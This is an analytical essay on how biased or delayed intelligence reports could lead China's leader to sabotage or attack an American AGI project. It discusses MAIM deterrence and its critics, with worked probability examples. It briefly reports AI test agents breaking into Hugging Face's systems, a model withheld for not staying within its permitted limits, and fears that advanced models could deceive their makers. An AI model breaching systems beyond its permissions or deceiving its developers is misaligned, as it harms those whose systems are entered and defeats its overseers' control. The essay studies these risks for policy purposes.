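On the day the regulator published its framework, a foreign ministry spokesman called American appeals to slow down AI "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook for holding back a rival. He had some grounds for suspicion. Two days earlier Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had written that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" to the world and that Washington should keep restricting chip sales to China. Anthropic was also preparing to go public. Sarah Sun, who founded a Chinese AI safety community in Shanghai, told the *New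 York Times* that statements like Amodei's make warnings about AI look more like a pretext for containment.

Chinese scholars of American policy have reached a similar view over a longer period. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, in an interview republished by her Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, said that three successive American administrations had all assumed that China was their most important competitor in AI. Most Chinese experts seem to agree, and anyone who does will expect American executives to sound alarmed whether or not they are. This view fits the wider belief, described by Tong Zhao, that Washington is looking for ways to weaken China.

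Suspicion about an executive's motives can greatly weaken the effect of a warning about AGI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Xi sees a 20% chance that an American company is close to AGI, and believes its chief executive would certainly issue a warning if it were. If he thinks an executive with nothing to warn about would say the same thing one time in five, the warning should raise his estimate to 56%. If he thinks the executive would say it four times in five, to win chip controls or impress investors, his estimate should rise only to 24%. Xi would be reasoning correctly in either case.

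A company's actions can be harder to dismiss, especially if they cost it money. Suppose the company then cancels a profitable product because it is too dangerous, and Xi thinks a company with nothing to hide would do that only one time in ten. His estimate should rise from 24% to 76%. In practice it should rise by less, because a model can be too unreliable to sell without being close to AGI.

Beijing's suspicion was never complete. On 26 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, and the foreign ministry said that it "attaches importance" to Trump's new name for AI, "super intelligence", according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Seven weeks later *Qiushi* published its own warning about human survival. A public line can change quickly, and officials may have been less dismissive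 in private all along. But while the ministry was calling such warnings fearmongering, a junior analyst who passed one on as credible was contradicting her government, as Soviet officers did when they warned of war after TASS had denied it.

### What Chinese engineers can see

There is a strong argument that distorted reporting does not matter much, because American companies release their models, outside testers score them, and the companies publish reports hundreds of pages long on what the models can do.

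China is also unusually well organized to read what foreigners publish. Hannas and Chang described its science and technology intelligence system in a 2021 study for CSET. State institutes, led by one founded by the government in Beijing in 1956, collect foreign journals, patents, conference papers and technical reports, index and translate them, and write analyses for companies, ministries and national leaders. Hannas and Chang concluded that China looks first to open sources, while American agencies use them mainly to support secret reporting. In a 2022 study they added that virtually all Chinese technology programmes benefit from foreign know-how, and that the United States had no comparable system for monitoring foreign technology. American AI companies publish mostly online and in English, so they are a nearly ideal subject for this system.

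News of American AI also reaches ordinary Chinese readers within days. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay about "alien minds" that laboratories grow rather than design, and admitted that no company had worked out how to monitor them. 观察者网's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报：异类心智正在诞生，恐将脱离掌控* (2026) ("OpenAI's Chief Scientist Sounds the Alarm") described it at length four days later. In July agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong Yan (2026) described the attack in an article on *Qiushi*'s website before the end of the month, compared the agents to a student who climbs out of an exam to search the teacher's desk for the answers, and blamed America's market-led policy.

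Many Chinese engineers have used American models themselves. On 8 September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from the best American systems by training their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic said that two Chinese companies had been passing some of their users' requests to Claude. Beijing rejects the accusations, and Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society calls them contested. If they are even partly true, some Chinese companies know these models better than any intelligence analyst. But a company that has secretly relied on an American model also has a reason not to tell its government how good that model is.

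The engineers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal* in September gave an unflattering account of their employers' progress, saying they still trailed American laboratories by months or more. Some thought the technology too immature to threaten humanity soon. Other public estimates of the American lead differ widely. Kommersant (2026), a Russian newspaper, quotes Trump as putting the lead at about a year.

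| Who | When | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Yu Xiaohui, head of a state institute | May 2026 | One or two model cycles on key technologies, each lasting weeks |
| Engineers at Chinese laboratories | September 2026 | Months or more |
| Experts consulted by VandeHei | September 2026 | About half a year |
| Donald Trump | September 2026 | About a year |

The estimates roughly follow the speakers' interests, with those of engineers and independent experts in between. VandeHei says nobody has a reliable way to measure the gap and that every new model resets it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, after American companies released new models. An official who reported in September that it ranked third would have been citing a real ranking that was two months old.

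Public evidence limits how far reports can stray. It would be very hard to persuade Xi that American AI was five years behind where it is, but much easier to mislead him by a few months, and in a fast race a decision could depend on those months. The evidence is also better on some questions than on others. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told the *Journal* that Chinese researchers may see fewer dangerous things because American laboratories are further ahead, and that they don't have the same habit of evaluating AI's effects on society. Between June 2025 and May 2026, only five of China's ten leading AI companies published the results of safety evaluations. Engineers with little practice in measuring dangerous abilities in Chinese models may underrate them in American ones.

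Chinese readers sometimes get incomplete versions of American writing on AI. In April 2025 a popular Chinese technology outlet published a summary of *AI 2027*, an American forecast of an intelligence explosion, less than a day after the forecast came out. The summary left out the parts of the timeline about China. A ministry analyst could read the original, but a busy superior who had seen only the summary might not know that anything was missing.

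### Models nobody outside can test

This check is weakening because American companies have begun to hold back their strongest systems. On 28 September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests. In November Axios reported, according to OhmyNews' *인류 지능 넘어선 AI, 우리는 '사육장의 소' 신세 될까*, that people inside OpenAI and Anthropic considered some unreleased models too risky ever to make public. One researcher feared that models much smarter than their makers would be able to deceive them.

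This could mislead an honest engineer. Suppose that in January her company's model, the best in China, is six months behind the best American one, and that American companies then stop releasing new models but keep developing them. Her company keeps improving at its usual pace. In July it matches the best publicly available American model, and she reports in good faith that the gap has closed. But the Americans are still six months ahead if they have kept up their old pace in private, and further ahead if their unreleased models have been speeding up their research.

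Officials who had promised parity would welcome her report, and nobody would have to alter a word of it.

Some information about the systems does get out. Chinese readers knew from OpenAI that a more capable unreleased model had taken part in the Hugging Face attack. American employees talk to journalists, and a company raising money will probably hint at what it has. But this evidence consists of claims by American companies, and Chinese officials have spent much of 2026 explaining why such claims should not be trusted.

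Xi might still learn something from Chinese laboratories that he can't learn from public sources. In late 2025 Brian Tse, who runs a safety organization in Beijing, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* that Chinese developers were less interested than Americans in AGI timelines or an intelligence explosion. This description was becoming outdated by the following summer. In July 2026 Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI, told his employees that the company would spend two years on AI systems that can improve themselves. If his engineers find that each model makes the next one noticeably easier to build, they will have direct evidence that the Americans, with more and better chips, may be going through the same thing faster. If self-improvement doesn't work for them, they may conclude too readily that it isn't working for the Americans either.

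The remaining way to learn about an unreleased American model is to steal information about it. That is a job for the Ministry of State Security, and engineers at Z.AI are unlikely to see its reports.

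## How inflated, deflated or late reports would affect a decision to attack

In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before China could build a bomb, but it held back, and China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites the episode as a precedent for what a government might do if a rival were about to pull far ahead in AI. If American companies were pulling ahead, Xi would decide whether to attack based on reports from officials who have their own reasons to exaggerate the danger, play it down or report it late.

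### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and his co-authors, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A rival that lost control of it would endanger everyone, and one that kept control could dominate everyone else. Other states would therefore sabotage the project. They could begin by covertly spoiling a training run, the long computation that produces a model, and go as far as bombing data centres.

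The proposal's backers call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, states threaten to attack in response to a rival's progress in AI, rather than in response to an attack. The backers think AI superpowers are already in this position. They want governments to make it safer by spelling out which acts of sabotage would follow which provocations, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them.

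A Chinese threat to stop an American AGI project can deter only if Chinese intelligence would detect a breakthrough, the news would reach Xi while he could still act, and the Americans believe that both would happen. Critics of MAIM have concentrated on detection.

### Whether anyone can see the breakthrough

Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that detection is harder than the proposal allows. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to watch, but a new algorithm can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed far less computing than its American rivals. A breakthrough could also happen faster than spies can report it, and at any of a dozen American laboratories, some with several sites. Spying on these laboratories would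 raise tensions, because the Americans could not tell whether a spy was checking on their progress or stealing their work. Each country would also have a reason to spread false information to make itself look further behind.

A government could therefore attack because of a false alarm. Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. A government could also miss a real breakthrough. A frightened government would have to choose between waiting for better evidence and attacking at once. If each side expected the other to attack when frightened, each would have a reason to attack first.

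Arnold thinks China has the easier job because American laboratories are poorly guarded. But ambiguous evidence makes it easier for Chinese officials to slant their reports. An analyst who sees a huge new American data centre can plausibly describe it as preparation for AGI or as extra capacity for ordinary customers, and she probably knows which description her superior expects.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), three researchers at RAND, raised a related worry in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, which assessed MAIM in March 2025, soon after it appeared. Mazarr restates their objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons, so the threat to attack isn't believable. No obvious threshold separates dangerous progress from ordinary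 progress, so each side would watch the other obsessively and could easily misread what it saw. They warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also doubted that the threat would deter anyone, because a country that gives up its project loses it just as surely as one whose project is destroyed, so it might as well race and hope to finish first.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility and premature attacks are dangers of any race to superintelligence, and that agreed warning steps and inspections would reduce them. They expect AI systems that do all the work of improving AI to need months or years to reach superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. They don't think deterrence needs a precise threshold. American generals have said they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival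 has tried to find out exactly how devastating it would have to be. A country determined to race would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down.

Their first reply is right that the temptation to attack doesn't depend on the theory, since Xi could decide to attack a data centre without it. But if Beijing adopted the theory as policy, its agencies would have to look for signs of an American breakthrough. They would probably find some, as KGB officers did when they were told to look for signs of a nuclear attack in Operation RYAN.

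An American company whose training run failed for unknown reasons would not know that China was warning it. This is another problem with their account, because they say both that early sabotage would show a rival that it had crossed a line and that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it.

Hendrycks and Khoja also say we should assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones. They may well be, but they would not decide whether to attack.

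### What makes an attack tempting

In another RAND study, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) concluded that the probability of war over AGI is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting it. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings. If American companies reached AGI first, the more likely attack would therefore be an American one on Chinese laboratories that were catching up, so Xi would need accurate reports about American intentions as well as American technology.

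In the newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) quotes the study's account of when an attack is most likely. Leaders would have to believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and the odds rise further if they expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. According to the study, leaders would weigh the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether they think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

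A simple rule shows how distorted reports affect a decision to attack. Suppose American AGI would do China 100 units of harm, and that the harm to China from an attack, including retaliation and the risk of a wider war, is measured on the same scale. If an attack would certainly work, Xi gains by attacking when the probability that AGI is near, multiplied by 100, exceeds the harm from attacking. An attack that would do China 25 units of harm is worthwhile above a probability of 0.25, and one that would do 75 units only above 0.75.

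The analyst in the earlier example received a single signal and hid it when it contradicted Xi's prior. The table compares what Xi would do after an honest report with what he would do after hers, assuming that hers leaves his prior unchanged.

| Xi's prior for "near" | Cost of attack | After an honest report | After a yes-man's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.31, attacks | 0.10, does not attack |
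| 0.1 | 75 | 0.31, does not attack | 0.10, does not attack |
| 0.9 | 25 | 0.69, attacks | 0.90, attacks |
| 0.9 | 75 | 0.69, does not attack | 0.90, attacks |

A yes-man's report leads to a different decision than an honest one only when Xi's prior and the honest estimate fall on opposite sides of the threshold for attacking. If Xi is skeptical of American progress and an attack would do China little harm, a deflated report prevents an attack that an honest one would trigger. If he is nearly convinced and an attack would do China great harm, an inflated report triggers an attack that an honest one would prevent. In both cases he does what he would have done without any report.

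Honest reporting can therefore lead to an attack, as it does in the first row, where AGI was not near in 69 out of 100 cases. Clark sees the same problem for Western governments, because officials who understand how powerful AI might become are more likely to consider attacking a rival's project. But keeping leaders ignorant is a poor solution, because a skeptical Xi might learn the truth suddenly from an American announcement and have little time to think.

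In the last row, Xi accepts a loss of 75 to avoid an expected loss of 69, so the inflated report does him little harm. But it leads to an attack on the Americans that an honest report would have prevented.

Some kinds of sabotage might have such a small downside for Xi that his officials' reports hardly matter. A deniable cyberattack with a downside of only 2 would be worthwhile above a probability of 0.02. He would still order it even if the analyst had misled him into lowering his estimate to 0.03.

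### Reports about everything else

Xi also depends on reports for the other numbers in the calculation. Suppose he puts the probability of AGI at 0.31, the harm from an attack at 25, and the attack's chance of success at 50%. The expected benefit is 15.5, which is less than the harm, so he should not attack. If his generals tell him the chance of success is 90%, the expected benefit rises to 27.9 and he attacks. Chinese officers in 1979 and Iraqi commanders in 2002 hid their forces' weaknesses from the leader before a war, and Xi's generals might do the same. The analyst could not correct them, because the military reports to Xi separately.

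The loss of 100 is also a belief, and probably the most important one. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI would not end nuclear deterrence, and that even a much stronger America could not safely invade China or force it to give up something vital. In another chapter, Karl Mueller of RAND suggests that Chinese leaders might be happy to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy them, in which case destroying the American project would be self-defeating. They might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company. A leader who thought this way might put the loss at 30. An attack that itself brought a loss of 25 would then be worthwhile only above a probability of 0.83.

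Mazarr, apparently writing in early 2026, reported that Chinese experts did not yet see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. This may have changed by the autumn, when Chinese officials and the party press were more openly worried. Reports about American hostility also affect how much Chinese leaders expect to lose from American AGI, since it would be far worse for China if the United States meant to subjugate it. A security service that describes every American move as hostile can therefore make an attack more likely even if it reports nothing about AGI. Mueller concludes that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for peace than how close it is.

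### When the report is late

A timely report lets a leader wait for more evidence before deciding. Suppose again that attacking means a loss of 25 for Xi, and that one "near" signal has raised his estimate to 0.31. If he waits for a second signal, there is a 38% chance that it also points to "near". If it does, his estimate rises to 0.64 and he attacks. If it doesn't, his estimate falls back to 0.1 and he accepts an expected loss of 10. Compared with attacking at once, waiting reduces his average loss from 25 to about 16 and the chance that he attacks from 100% to 38%.

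Waiting for a second signal works only if AGI does not arrive in the meantime. If the first report took a year to reach the leader through the hierarchy, there may be no time for a second, and he will have to decide on the evidence he has. In that case, a rule that would have led to an attack in 38 cases out of 100 leads to one every time.

Delay can also rule out less costly ways to attack. Planting malicious software in an American data centre may take many months, while missiles are ready now. Suppose the covert operation would have cost 25 and missiles would cost 75. At a probability of 0.64, Xi would have ordered the covert operation if he had heard in time, but missiles are not worth the cost, so he does nothing. At 0.88, he launches them. A late report therefore leaves him to choose between a hasty, costly attack and no attack, when a few months earlier he could have tried sabotage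 or telephoned Washington.

Haste also weakens the checks that might catch a false report. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required cutting short the government's usual procedures. Xi has fewer such procedures to follow, and could order an attack on the basis of one agency's report before any other agency had seen it.

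The same reporting delay is more dangerous in a faster race. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the collection that the greatest risk comes from a long period before AGI when rivals have to guess at each other's progress, and that a fast and transparent race might be safer. Her argument depends on leaders learning what transparency reveals. A report that takes six months to reach Xi may still be useful in a race that lasts ten years but not in one that lasts one year.

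### What American planners cannot count on

If warnings often fail to reach Xi, Beijing's silence is weak evidence that it isn't alarmed, though American officials might take it as reassurance. Xi may object only when the news finally reaches him, by which time he has few options left. A company that expects Beijing to overlook its project has little reason to fear a Chinese threat of sabotage, however seriously Xi means it.

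Messages meant to reassure China's leaders can also fail to reach them. Suppose an American company tries to build AGI and fails, and Washington privately tells Beijing. If a Chinese official reports this as credible and the Americans turn out to be lying, his superiors may conclude that he fell for disinformation, as Stalin seems to have concluded about his ambassador in Berlin. An agency whose budget depends on the American threat has another reason to leave the message out of its reports.

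Defences are useful partly because they would limit the damage from an attack even if nobody in Beijing had reported on them accurately. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing to counter new AI-enabled weapons. Dispersed, reinforced and duplicated data centres could also deter Xi, but only if he heard about them, and a general who wanted to attack might not mention them.

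Defences also have drawbacks. Mueller notes that a country has to pay for most of them in advance, that they would slow AI development, and that an attacker can target whichever weak point remains. Hendrycks and Khoja also warn that heavily fortifying AI projects could look like a drastic escalation. If an American data centre were built inside a mountain, Chinese officials might well report its location as proof that it was doing important work.

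### Getting accurate news to Xi

The simplest way around the hierarchy is for leaders to speak to each other. This gets the message delivered, but the other leader may not believe it. Truman told Stalin about the atomic bomb, and Carter told Deng that he opposed China's invasion of Vietnam, but neither conversation had much visible effect on what the other leader did next.

Reassurance is especially hard to believe, because a government with something to hide would offer it too. Suppose Xi thinks there is a 50% chance that an American company is close to AGI, and the president tells him that none is. If the president would certainly say this when it was true, and nine times in ten when it was false, Xi's estimate should fall only to 47%. If Chinese experts inspected the companies instead, and a company with a secret breakthrough could fool them only one time in five, a clean result would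 lower his estimate from 50% to 17%, below the threshold for an attack that costs 25.

American companies would probably resist inspections. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also contributors to the collection, point out that the civilian and military uses of AI are so closely entangled that inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets. The accusation that Chinese developers have already copied American models would make it even harder to agree on such access.

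RAND researchers have argued that some cooperation over AGI would probably help both countries avoid an unwanted war, but won't happen without deliberate diplomacy. Using a series of game-theory models, Root (2026) found in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that accumulating dangers, such as misuse or misaligned AI, could create the conditions for rivals to cooperate.

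The AI incident channel that the two governments agreed to open in September 2026 is a start, though it suits sudden events best. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face that July had instead entered a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might have mistaken the accident for an American attack, and a quick explanation could have prevented retaliation. But a company can move steadily towards AGI without causing any incident, so the channel may carry nothing about the most important development until very late.

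The channel's value will also depend on who receives the messages. Mao's agencies all saw the American assurance about Taiwan in 1962, so none of them could easily misrepresent it to him. If only the foreign ministry sees a message about an AI accident, the generals may continue to describe the accident to Xi as an attack. The two governments could reduce this risk by sending every message to several agencies on each side and testing the channel regularly.

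Exchanges between scientists could help with slower developments. A Chinese researcher who has spent years arguing with American colleagues will be better at telling a real advance from a sales pitch. He would still need the kind of access to Xi that Velikhov had to Gorbachev. China's counter-espionage law and travel rules also discourage the conversations he would learn from, and colleagues at home may suspect that he has adopted American views.

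Published evidence avoids some of these problems because nobody has to vouch for a private source. If American companies regularly published test results for their unreleased models, Chinese engineers, journalists, diplomats and intelligence officers would all see them, and an official who left them out would risk being contradicted. In the earlier example, a warning had about a 76% chance of reaching Xi by two routes, and a third route as short as the second would raise this to 91%. Officials can still hold back public information, though, as J Prefecture did with public complaints.

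Companies would have to publish the results on a fixed schedule, whether they were reassuring or alarming. If companies published only the reassuring ones, Beijing would have good reason to treat a gap as a warning. But the alarming results could push a leader over his threshold for attack, and Washington may not want to tell Xi that an American company is a year from AGI.

The promises Mazarr recommends would make this less dangerous. He proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects, and that America show restraint in how it uses new capabilities, so that China has less reason to expect domination. Such promises are easy to break, and Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for them to be enough on their own. But they could lower the loss Xi expects without hiding anything from him. If restraint halved that loss to 50 and an attack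 still meant a loss of 25, the threshold for attacking would rise to 0.5, and an honest estimate of 0.31 would not give him a reason to attack.
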